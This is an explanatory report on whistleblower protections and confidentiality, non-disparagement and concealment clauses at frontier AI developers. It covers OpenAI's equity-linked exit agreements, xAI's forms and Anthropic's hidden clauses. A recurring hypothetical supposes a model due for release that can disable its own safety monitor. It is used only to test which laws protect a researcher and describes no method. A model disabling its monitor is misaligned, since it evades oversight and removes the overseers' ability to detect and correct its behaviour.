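# Whistleblowing rights and confidentiality terms at frontier AI developers

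## What AI employees sign and which disclosures the law already protects

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. At a frontier AI developer (a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), the insider is often a researcher who has seen a test result that nobody outside the company has seen. The contracts she signed mostly restrict disclosure, but public law overrides them for some disclosures to some recipients. A recipient can be a manager, the board, an outside evaluator, a regulator, the press or the public.

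Outsiders depend heavily on AI employees who report problems. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, attribute this partly to the opacity of the models and partly to government's shortage of technical staff. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite figures showing that in other industries whistleblowers expose 40% of frauds, while internal audits expose 16.5%. Unlike fraud, much of what worries AI researchers is legal, and that difference matters a great deal under whistleblower statutes.

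### The documents, in the order an employee meets them

OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement*, a form for job applicants, sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It excludes a few kinds of claim, including those that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal statute on fraud at publicly traded companies, keeps out of arbitration.

On joining, an employee signs a confidentiality and invention agreement, which gives the company her inventions and requires her to keep its information secret. The form that every xAI employee must sign became public when the company sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, and attached it to its *Complaint* (2025). The signer promises secrecy during and after her employment, unless her work requires a disclosure or an officer of the company authorises it. The definition of confidential information begins with trade secrets, source code and know-how,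 but it also covers "any other non-public information that a competitor of Company could use" to the company's disadvantage. This catch-all is the part that matters most for safety warnings, because a rival's sales staff could use the news that an xAI model had failed a safety test. That news therefore seems to fall within the definition even though it has no technical content. The signer also agrees that any actual or threatened breach causes the company irreparable injury, and that xAI may seek a court order against her without posting the bond that courts often require.

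Employees also sign equity documents, which grant shares, options or similar units that vest (become the employee's own) over a period of years. Ganz and Koch, working from self-reported data, put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock in two sales within a year and a half of joining. xAI says it arranged both sales, which suggests that an employee of a private company may need its help to turn shares into money, even if nobody threatens to take them away. For a time, OpenAI's grant agreements let departing staff keep vested equity only if they signed a release.

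During employment, internal information policies determine who may open which files, where copies may go and who may talk to outsiders. A company can usually change these policies without having employees sign anything new. xAI, for example, lists a written policy, security training that ends with a test, encrypted laptops and a dedicated security team. Such rules create a separate risk for whistleblowers, because an employer can dismiss an employee for copying a file without disputing that her warning was true.

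Employees who leave may have two more documents to sign. In xAI's termination certificate, the employee confirms that she has kept all her promises, searched for every company document and returned what she found. She also agrees to let xAI inspect her personal systems to check that she has deleted the rest. A researcher who had kept a test report as evidence would have to give it back or sign a false statement.

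The separation agreement usually contains a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer. In the form that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff, the release covers claims "known or unknown" and lists "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)" among many examples. The release bars lawsuits but does not restrict what the employee can say. If the company demoted an employee in March for raising an alarm and she signs in June, she gives up her remedy for the demotion, unless the law does not let people waive that claim. The release stops at the date of signing, so it would not cover later retaliation. The same form has a carve-out, wording that exempts certain disclosures from the restrictions. It lets her file charges with a state or federal agency and give information in an agency's investigation, but she waives any money that such a case might bring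 her.

### Three promises about speech

OpenAI's form also placed more than one kind of restriction on what the signer could say. People tend to call all such terms "NDAs". Examples of statements that would break only one of the promises show the differences best.

A confidentiality clause is a promise not to reveal defined company information, whether or not it is critical of the company. For example, a signer could not say "The next model's monitor reads its private reasoning, and it works beautifully," because that fact is secret, even though the statement is praise and doesn't mention a contract.

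A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true statements or public information. For example, someone who has signed one cannot say, "Going by its own published tests, the company released its last model too soon," even though any newspaper reader could.

A concealment clause forbids the signer to reveal that the agreement, or one of its clauses, exists. For example, the signer could not say "My exit agreement has a non-disparagement clause," even though that sentence reveals nothing about any model and, if stated neutrally, criticises no one.

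OpenAI's 2024 form required the signer to keep its terms secret permanently from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, that even acknowledging the agreement breached it. The form also defined "contract provisions" as proprietary information, so the sentence about the exit agreement might have breached the confidentiality clause too.

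The carve-outs are hard to use without a lawyer. The non-disparagement paragraph in the OpenAI form exempts the exercise of protected rights "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived by agreement". An employment lawyer could say which rights those are, but a machine-learning researcher reading the form at home will probably assume that silence is safer. When people withhold lawful speech out of such fear, lawyers call it a chilling effect. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, notes that an NDA can deter people even where a court might refuse to enforce it, because nobody knows beforehand what the court will do. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee, from an anonymous survey, who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. One response is little evidence of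 how common that belief is, but under California law it is largely mistaken when the employee has a crime to report.

### Why companies want secrecy

Much of this paperwork has the legitimate purpose of protecting trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An owner who lets staff talk freely may lose the legal protection. When xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, it attached its staff confidentiality agreements to show that it had taken such steps, according to *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. A lawyer drafting the joining agreement therefore has a reason to write it broadly that is unrelated to critics.

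AI developers also fear theft of their designs. xAI alleges that Li copied its files to a personal system in July 2025, three days before he resigned, renamed and compressed them to hide what he was doing, and later admitted it in writing with his lawyer present. It also alleges that he had accepted a job at OpenAI by then. Li did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and xAI neither named OpenAI as a defendant in its suit against him nor alleged that he ended up working there, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again in June. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*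 (2026).

Some confidentiality also serves the public. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a competitor's model weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model itself) by hiring someone with access to them. Such a law might also protect the publication of details that help criminals or foreign powers reproduce a dangerous capability. Confidentiality also supports candour inside the company. Safety teams rely on written records of their concerns, many of which come to nothing, and people write fewer memos when they expect them to appear in a newspaper.

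Wilson and colleagues reply that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets. That is somewhat reassuring, but the number would also be low if the law scared people out of coming forward. Their other argument seems stronger. The finding that a model is dangerous need not be a trade secret, even if the company's method of testing it is. And the fear that a rival will steal a design is no reason to withhold it from a regulator who can keep it confidential.

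### The researcher and the monitor

A hypothetical case helps to compare the laws. A researcher at a frontier AI developer learns that a model due for release can disable its monitor, the separate system that watches the model's behaviour and alerts staff to problems. No law forbids the release. She could warn someone briefly that the model can disable its monitor, but to convince an expert she would have to explain fully how it does so, which would reveal the model's design. She could go to the board, a regulator, a journalist or an outside evaluator (a private organisation that tests models for dangers).

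She risks her job and, with it, any unvested equity. Ganz and Koch point out that if her work visa depends on her employer, dismissal also threatens her right to stay in the country. She could also be sued for breach of contract and, if she gives the full explanation, for disclosing trade secrets. Suppose she works in California.

### What the existing statutes cover

A researcher who discloses the full explanation could in theory be prosecuted for theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, but a civil suit is more likely. The crime requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the secret's owner, and a researcher who only wants to warn people has no obvious intent of that kind.

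The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects individuals, including contractors and consultants, from liability under federal and state trade secret law for some disclosures (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). They may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity does not cover disclosures to evaluators or journalists.

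The immunity also applies, on its wording, only to trade secret claims. xAI sued Li for breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. A whistleblower facing the same claims could raise the immunity against only the trade secret claim. She might persuade a court that public policy bars the contract claim, but she could not count on it. The immunity also does not prevent her employer from dismissing her.

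Any agreement an employer makes with an employee about trade secrets or confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. The penalty for omitting this notice is slight. In a trade secret suit against an employee who didn't receive it, the company cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or its lawyers' fees.

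The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from dismissing or otherwise retaliating against an employee for disclosing information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI developers, most of which have their headquarters in the state. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but she need not be right. The protection holds even when reporting is part of her job, which helps safety researchers in particular. In some other states, Ganz and Koch note, an employer can argue that an employee whose job is to find faults was only doing that job, not whistleblowing. An employer who breaks the California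 rule owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, in addition to other remedies, though the penalty alone is small compared with the equity figures above.

Section 1102.5 also bars any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents such reports. The same phrase appeared in the bill that became SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and LawAI doubted that it would cover an NDA written for one individual. A standard form that every employee must sign looks much more like a policy.

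Subdivision (g) of the section is a more serious limit. As worded, it excludes an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. An employee who gives a prosecutor trade secrets as proof of a crime may therefore lose her state protection against dismissal, even though the federal immunity protects her from a trade secret suit.

Two other California laws don't limit who may receive a disclosure, so they might protect public disclosure. Under the California Labor Code's *§ 232.5*, an employer may not forbid employees to disclose information about working conditions, make them sign away that right, or punish them for using it. The section does not permit employees to disclose proprietary information or trade secrets. A broken fire door is a working condition, but a model that can disable its monitor probably isn't, unless it endangers the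 people in the building. Federal labour law may also displace the section where employees complain jointly about conditions, though not where the complaint concerns health or safety, according to the law firm handbook Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021), the Silenced No More Act, has restricted what employment contracts may contain since 1 January 2022. An employer may not require anyone to sign away the right to disclose information about "unlawful acts in the workplace" as a condition of employment or in exchange for a raise, and may not put such a term in a separation agreement. A non-disparagement clause that covers workplace conditions must state an exception for harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". Employers must give departing employees at least five business days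 to consult a lawyer. General releases remain lawful.

It is unclear what "in the workplace" covers. In *Civil Rights Department Releases Guidance Addressing Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2022), the director of the California Civil Rights Department, which enforces the law, linked the change to the #MeToo movement and the silencing of victims. The Act's definition is wider than harassment, but a company that unlawfully releases a dangerous model has not obviously done something "in the workplace". The exception for secrets is also unclear. Employers may still protect their proprietary information, their trade secrets and any confidential information "that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace". If that limit applies only to confidential information, trade secrets stay protected even when they are evidence of a crime.

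Beyond these four laws, protection is patchy. AI has no federal whistleblower statute of its own, unlike railways, food, aviation and nuclear power. Two whistleblower lawyers explain in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of publicly traded companies who report securities matters. The US securities regulator also forbids companies to impede reports to it. Courts in most states let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. LawAI thinks that firing someone for whistleblowing in aid of public safety often qualifies, but Wilson and colleagues report that courts have required the employee to point to a specific statutory violation. Even a good claim can take years. Federal investigators spent nearly four years on the complaint of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower.

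### Lawful dangers and public warnings

In the monitor case, neither section 1102.5 nor the trade secret immunity protects the researcher, whomever she tells, because both require a suspected violation of law and she has none to report. She would have no claim under section 1102.5 even if the company dismissed her for telling its own board. LawAI describes a similar case, in which tests show that a model can give a would-be bioweapon maker extremely effective help and the company releases it anyway. An employee who reported this to the government would have had no protection under section 1102.5 unless the release happened to break some law.

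She might look for an indirect violation. If the company had told investors that the monitor was reliable, that statement might amount to fraud, which she could report. OpenAI employees made a similar argument in a 2024 complaint to the securities regulator. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this reasoning, employees have nothing to report if their company makes no public promises about safety. This gives companies a bad incentive to avoid such promises.

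Some states use a different test. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", and New York's law also covers dangers to the public. The researcher would have a much better case under either law, though she would still have to show that the danger was specific enough.

If she instead has reasonable cause to believe that the release would break a law, who she tells matters a good deal.

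| Recipient | Does section 1102.5 bar retaliation? | Does the trade secret immunity apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Yes, as people with authority over her | Hardly needed, since the secret stays inside the company |
| An outside evaluator | No | No |
| A regulator | Yes, but perhaps not if she reveals trade secrets | Yes, in confidence and solely to report the violation |
| A journalist | No | No |

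Leaving out the evaluator is odd, since it may be the recipient best able to judge whether the employee is right. The evaluator is neither a public body nor part of her company, so she can speak to it safely only if the company has agreed to it.

Ganz and Koch describe protection for public disclosure, even in cases of grave danger, as unprecedented in the United States. That is slightly too strong, because the Silenced No More Act already stops employers from using a contract to forbid talk about unlawful acts in the workplace, including in public. But they are essentially right about cases like that of the researcher with the monitor, where no law was broken. If she gives a journalist only the short warning, she probably reveals no trade secret, but she does reveal non-public information that a competitor could use. That is enough to breach an agreement like xAI's, and none of the four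 statutes clearly prevents her employer from dismissing her for it. She can only hope that a court will find the dismissal, or the contract, contrary to public policy, and she cannot find that out until after she has spoken.

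## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity, 2019 to 2024

Between 2019 and 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose pay they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). She reported that the exit agreement bound staff for life, and that anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. On 22 May, Vox published Piper's second article with copies of the documents, so readers can trace how the threat worked clause by clause.

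### A release that was more than a release

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which give the holder a share of future profits. A typical package was a $300,000 salary and about $500,000 a year in units, according to Business Insider. The rules for the units appear in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding document of a holding company for staff equity. A quarter of each grant vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three.

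Section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a general release of claims covering everything up to her departure. If she didn't, her vested units fell to zero. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

A new employee who read this had little reason to worry, because a general release ordinarily gives up legal claims and does not restrict speech. But the "General Release" that OpenAI sent to departing employees also contained the concealment clause described earlier and a non-disparagement clause with no end date. In return, OpenAI offered only to let the employee keep her vested units.

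Even after a departing employee signed, OpenAI could take back the units if it later established a breach, and it could also claim damages and recover its legal fees. The form made the signer liable for disclosures by her family, so even a remark by her husband about the terms could be a breach.

The form lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days. An employee who missed that deadline formally had another 53 days to deliver a release acceptable to OpenAI. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and learned by email that not signing "could impact your equity", and that this was true for everyone. Vox reported that most people gave in. The form nevertheless required signers to declare that they were signing without duress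 and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

The seven-day limit may have been lawful in itself, since a week without a public holiday contains exactly the five business days that California requires. But Chambord Benton-Hayes, one of four employment law experts Vox consulted, called the link to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements before it tied them to equity. A former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit and gave its staff no equity, signed one that put no equity at risk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later dated the equity provision to 2019.

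### Shutting people out of share sales

One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents with a different threat, that he would not be eligible for "future tender events or other liquidity opportunities" if he did not sign.

To sell their units, OpenAI unit-holders had to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which a private company lets staff and former staff sell their holdings to approved buyers. Section 7.2 of the Aestas agreement barred them from transferring units in any other way without the company's consent. Under section 7.9, the manager (another OpenAI entity, for which the chief executive, Sam Altman, signed) decided when a sale took place, at what price, how many units people could sell and who could take part.

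A former employee who later worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described the restriction's practical effect in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post that invited former staff to declare whether they were free to criticise the company. The commenter had wanted to sell earlier but found only intermittent opportunities, and OpenAI had refused requests to donate the equity or give it to a colleague.

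Suppose two former employees each hold units worth $2 million at the price of the latest sale. OpenAI cancels the first person's units and bars the second from all future sales. The second person still owns $2 million on paper and may do well if the company eventually pays out profits or lists its shares. Until then, she can't sell the units to buy a house, and she bears the whole risk that they lose their value. The first page of the Aestas agreement contained a warning to holders that the company might never make a profit.

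Exclusion therefore gave OpenAI most of the leverage that cancellation did, while still letting the company truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. It was also easier to use, because OpenAI only had to leave a person off a list, whereas recovering units from someone who had signed required establishing a breach. OpenAI could still exclude people after they signed, so even those who had accepted every term had a reason to keep the company's goodwill. The sums were large, as a sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

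The Aestas agreement also let OpenAI remove a member if it determined in good faith that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then reduce her units to zero. This wording is narrower than Vox's description of a power over anyone the company had dismissed, but a company could easily argue that a prominent public critic was harming its interests. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for fair market value. This power is milder because she is paid, though she loses any later growth. Former staff told Vox that they took little comfort when the company gave up one power, because the agreement gave it so many others.

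When Vox asked about exclusion, OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. The answer covered people who had joined a competitor but not those who had refused to sign.

People who leave OpenAI still worry about being able to sell their equity. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just founded a company and was trying not to think about his vested equity, which he could not yet sell and called a "huge proportion of my net worth". He did not report any threat to it, but someone in his position would have good reason to take one seriously.

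### What Daniel Kokotajlo turned down

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He was one of eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

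Kokotajlo said the exit papers and his exchanges with OpenAI made it clear that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision not to sign. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo was unsure how to value it but guessed that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

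By refusing to sign the exit papers, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI using public information and to give his opinion of its conduct. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing what he had learned inside the company. He did not yet know what he wanted to say, but in June he used his freedom to criticise the company to sign an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public.

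Piper's first article reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity, while OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled anyone's. Both accounts can be true, because he left in April and OpenAI withdrew the threat on 23 May, probably before his 60 days had run out. If the company kept its word, he lost nothing. Neither he nor the colleagues who signed could have known this when they made their decisions.

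This also limits what OpenAI's clean record can prove. If nearly everyone signs, the company has hardly anyone whose equity it could cancel.

### What the executives had signed

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. She asked OpenAI's spokesperson whether the policy had changed, and the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

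The next day, Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and apologised for a provision in the exit documents about cancelling equity. He said he had not known about it and should have. Kwon told staff in an internal message that the team had caught the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

The documents that Vox obtained bear Altman's and Kwon's signatures. Altman signed the Aestas agreement in three places on the same page on 10 April 2023. The agreement contains both the 60-day rule and the manager's control over sales. Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the separation letter that went to a departing employee in 2024. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release itself for the company.

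Altman signed the Aestas agreement, but he may well not have known about section 7.5(c). The agreement runs to more than fifty dense pages, and chief executives often sign such documents on their lawyers' advice without reading every clause. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge, the company did not directly answer.

Kwon's position is harder to defend. His short letter tells the employee in one plain sentence that she must sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Understanding what such a letter means is also part of a general counsel's job. He may have meant that the team had only recently realised how harsh the policy was, but the policy was clear to anyone who read the letter.

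The emails to departing staff also make it less likely that the terms were an oversight. A representative who told one leaver that the company was "just doing things by the book" was applying a rule. When one leaver resisted, someone must have decided to replace the threat of cancellation with the threat of exclusion. Vox could not establish who authorised that second threat. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg.

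### The memo of 23 May

Altman first told former staff that anyone worried about an old agreement could contact him and the company would fix it, which left each person to approach the company alone. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, OpenAI said it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the recipient had signed the exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms in any other contract the recipient had signed. (A non-solicitation term restricts attempts to recruit the company's staff or win over its customers.) In a separate statement, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

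Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. It excluded people whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Employees usually get such terms by negotiating individually, so the exclusion probably applied mostly to senior people, who may also have known the most.

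OpenAI made no comparable promise about share sales. Vox called the company's statement a huge step forward from Altman's first apology, but urged it to commit to letting people sell their shares whether or not they had signed anything or criticised the company.

The emails also differed from person to person. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which covers the whole agreement but describes only an intention the company could change. It permanently released others from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions but left every other clause in force.

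The METR employee wondered whether an email could have any legal effect, because the form allowed amendments only in a writing signed by both parties. That worry was probably overdone, since the form treats waivers separately from amendments and a party can usually give up a right that exists for its own benefit. But under the form, waiving one provision does not waive any other unless the waiver expressly says so. An employee with the narrower email was therefore free to criticise OpenAI but still formally bound to conceal the agreement.

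At least one person read the email this way. The 2017 employee wanted to announce the release publicly, then noticed that doing so would reveal that an obligation had existed. The employee stayed silent, wrote to the human resources department for permission, and got it.

None of the emails lifted the duty to keep company information secret. The form left the confidentiality agreement from the start of employment "in full force and effect". If the researcher from the monitor example had worked at OpenAI and received the memo, she could have told a journalist that the company releases models too quickly, but not that its next model can disable its monitor.

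### Would the agreements have held up?

The main argument against the agreements is that they lacked consideration, which is what each side to a contract must give in exchange for the other's promise. Under contract law, a party that only hands over what it already owes has given no consideration. Under OpenAI's form, the employee received only her own vested units. If those were already hers, she received nothing in exchange for her lifelong promise of silence, and the whole agreement fails. The METR employee reported later receiving legal advice that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

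OpenAI could reply that the departing employee never owned the units outright. She had accepted them on the condition that she would sign a release when she left, so the exchange took place when she received the units, and her signature only completed it. This is a good defence of the part of the form that gives up legal claims, because the equity papers required that release.

The Aestas agreement is a much weaker defence of the non-disparagement clause than of the release of claims. It required employees to release claims about matters up to their departure, which is different from restricting what they may say for the rest of their lives. To defend the clause, the company would have to rely on its right to a release in an acceptable "form and substance". If that phrase allowed the company to add any promise, it would also have allowed it to demand half of each departing employee's savings.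 Courts generally expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith, and would probably limit the phrase to the terms of the release itself.

On a fair reading of the agreement, a departing employee could have met the condition by writing her own plain release and delivering it within the 60 days, and some people concluded that employees should do this. But she would have risked losing her equity if a court decided that OpenAI could refuse her version.

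The company would have had a stronger legal position if it had offered something new. The Aestas agreement does not entitle holders to take part in a sale, so a promise to let them do so might well count as consideration. This may be why OpenAI turned to threatening exclusion from sales when the employee with a lawyer held out. The standard form made no such promise, so this argument does not help the company against people who signed that form.

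OpenAI reportedly dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, which he disputes. By his account, he was close to vesting equity worth nearly $1 million, and the company offered it to him if he signed an exit agreement. He refused. Because the equity was not yet his, the company was offering him a real exchange for his silence.

A mutual clause is also easier for the company to enforce, because the employee gains a promise she did not have before. The memo of 23 May thus kept in force the agreements a court was most likely to uphold, and released employees from many that a court might have struck down anyway.

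California's Silenced No More Act gave departing employees a second argument against the agreement. The 2024 form mentions sexual harassment and "protected rights", but does not appear to include the exception for unlawful conduct that the Act requires in clauses covering workplace conditions. This argument would help an employee who wanted to expose discrimination more than one who thought a lawful product was dangerous.

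Nobody seems to have tested any of these arguments. The form required disputes to go to private arbitration, so even a ruling in an employee's favour might not have reached the other signers.

### Why people stayed quiet anyway

A former employee considering publishing a critical essay in 2023 had to decide without such a ruling. If she held $2 million in units and her lawyer saw a 10% chance that OpenAI could enforce the clause, her expected loss from publishing was $200,000, plus legal fees, while most of the benefit of a useful warning would go to other people. She therefore had a strong reason to keep quiet even though the clause was probably unenforceable.

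The form also made her liable for all the damage that a breach might cause, so she could lose more than her units. Vox put OpenAI's value at about $80 billion at the time, so a fall of 0.1 per cent would be $80 million. OpenAI would have struggled to prove that one essay caused such a fall, but she would have had to pay a lawyer to argue this, and the loser of an arbitration generally paid both sides' fees.

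The concealment clause made her uncertainty worse. She could show the agreement to a lawyer, but she could not compare it with former colleagues' agreements, split the cost of a legal opinion with them, or ask whether anyone had broken the clause without being penalized.

The first-hand evidence is more mixed than this reasoning suggests. The METR employee did not recall weighing the financial penalties and had assumed that the clause could not cover true and reasonable criticism. The employee also thought that suing anyone over such criticism would be against OpenAI's interests. Signing probably still had some effect, because someone whose work depends on AI companies' trust wants a reputation for keeping agreements and may therefore obey a clause that no court would enforce.

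This account comes from one person, who had sold all their OpenAI equity in 2023 and so had less to lose than most. Another commenter doubted that former staff working in government and safety testing felt much constrained in their official work, since people in those jobs avoid attacking particular companies anyway. However, these comments come from people who were willing to discuss the agreement in public, and the people it frightened most are the least likely to have done so.

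The METR employee thought other pressures did more than the non-disparagement clause to keep researchers quiet. Companies could become less receptive to a critic's research proposals, enforce their information policies more strictly against her, or make life harder for her friends who still worked there. Most importantly, confidentiality agreements already covered any criticism that drew on inside information, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only when her criticism relied on public information.

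## Anthropic's hidden clauses and what outsiders infer from silence

A few weeks after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, Anthropic faced a similar accusation. Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees and had a reputation for greater caution. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to disparage the company or tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no threat to vested equity. His claim relied on private information that he said he could not share, so readers could not verify it at first.

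They also had trouble working out what he meant, because his original wording did not say how many employees Anthropic had asked. One current employee took it to mean all of them and was confused, having just reread the contract they signed when they joined and found no such clause. Another commenter replied that this proved little, because OpenAI's staff had also learned of their clause only when they left. Habryka then added the words "at least some".

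### What one former employee had signed

*Neel Nanda's Shortform* soon provided evidence that Habryka could not. Nanda, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He received a cash payment under a separation agreement and had no equity to lose. He did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind, so Anthropic had probably made such an offer at least twice.

Nanda published the text of both clauses. In the non-disparagement clause, he and Anthropic each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so even a true remark would break the promise if it was disparaging. In the concealment clause, they agreed to keep secret the "terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances that led to his departure. Someone who had left over a safety dispute could not have said so under this wording, even neutrally.

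The agreement had exceptions, based on British law, for protected disclosures under the UK's whistleblowing statute, reports of crimes to law enforcement and reports of regulatory breaches to a regulator. These exceptions applied to the whole agreement, including the concealment clause. They would probably not have helped someone who simply thought Anthropic's lawful strategy was unwise.

This agreement was much milder than OpenAI's form. If Nanda had refused to sign, he would have lost only the payment and none of his savings. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated changes to its other terms. The agreement was probably easier to enforce than OpenAI's, because Anthropic gave him new money and a promise in return for his. Yet he did not contest the two clauses. He later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing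 to sign.

The secrecy also affected Nanda's praise of Anthropic. He had recommended that several friends take safety jobs there. If he advised any of them while the agreement was in force, they could not have known that Anthropic had paid him never to criticise the company.

Anthropic released him from both clauses when he asked, and his criticism was mild. He worried that the company was too willing to advance AI capabilities and that it had not clearly explained in public why its policy had changed since the first Claude model. He remained broadly a fan and said he would seriously consider returning in the right circumstances.

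### How Anthropic worded its reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to Habryka in the same thread. He wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo to its former staff.

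Some people who left Anthropic may not have signed a severance agreement, although the phrase "by default" suggests that everyone did. Companies usually offer these agreements only to people they dismiss or lay off, and one employee who left in June 2023 reported that Anthropic never offered him one. Commenters asked whether people who resigned were also offered them, and under what conditions, but McCandlish's replies left this unclear.

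McCandlish's statement about secrecy caused the most trouble. He wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement "is free to state that fact", and that the company regretted that some agreements "were unclear on this point". This could mean that Anthropic was now giving signers permission to speak, or that they had always had permission and the agreements were just poorly drafted. Habryka read it the second way and called it false, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade any mention of the clause. Nanda's agreement supports Habryka, since it required its own existence to be kept confidential. Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about that agreement, which is plausible because the company used different contracts in different countries.

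In a follow-up reply on LessWrong (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that everyone was "now free to talk" about having signed one, regardless of any earlier non-disclosure term. The word "now" makes this a grant of permission. Habryka had asked him to confirm directly that Anthropic had used such agreements, and he still did not.

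The permission to criticise was narrower. If someone who had signed raised concerns about safety at Anthropic, the company would welcome the feedback and not enforce the agreement. A former employee could therefore say that Anthropic's published safety tests looked weak, but could not be sure she was free to say that it overcharged customers or treated contractors badly. A commenter asked whether Anthropic intended to enforce the agreements for everything except safety, and McCandlish did not address this in his second answer.

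He also promised only that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses, which is weaker than releasing people from them. Nanda got a full release by writing to the company and encouraged others to do the same, though he could not guarantee that Anthropic would release everyone. As with Sam Altman's first offer to former OpenAI staff, each person had to approach the company alone.

Anthropic handled mutual agreements differently from OpenAI, which had excluded people with mutual clauses from its release. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, for example under mutual agreements. The company apparently still could not criticise its former employees, even though it had given them more freedom to criticise it.

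### The promise in company policy

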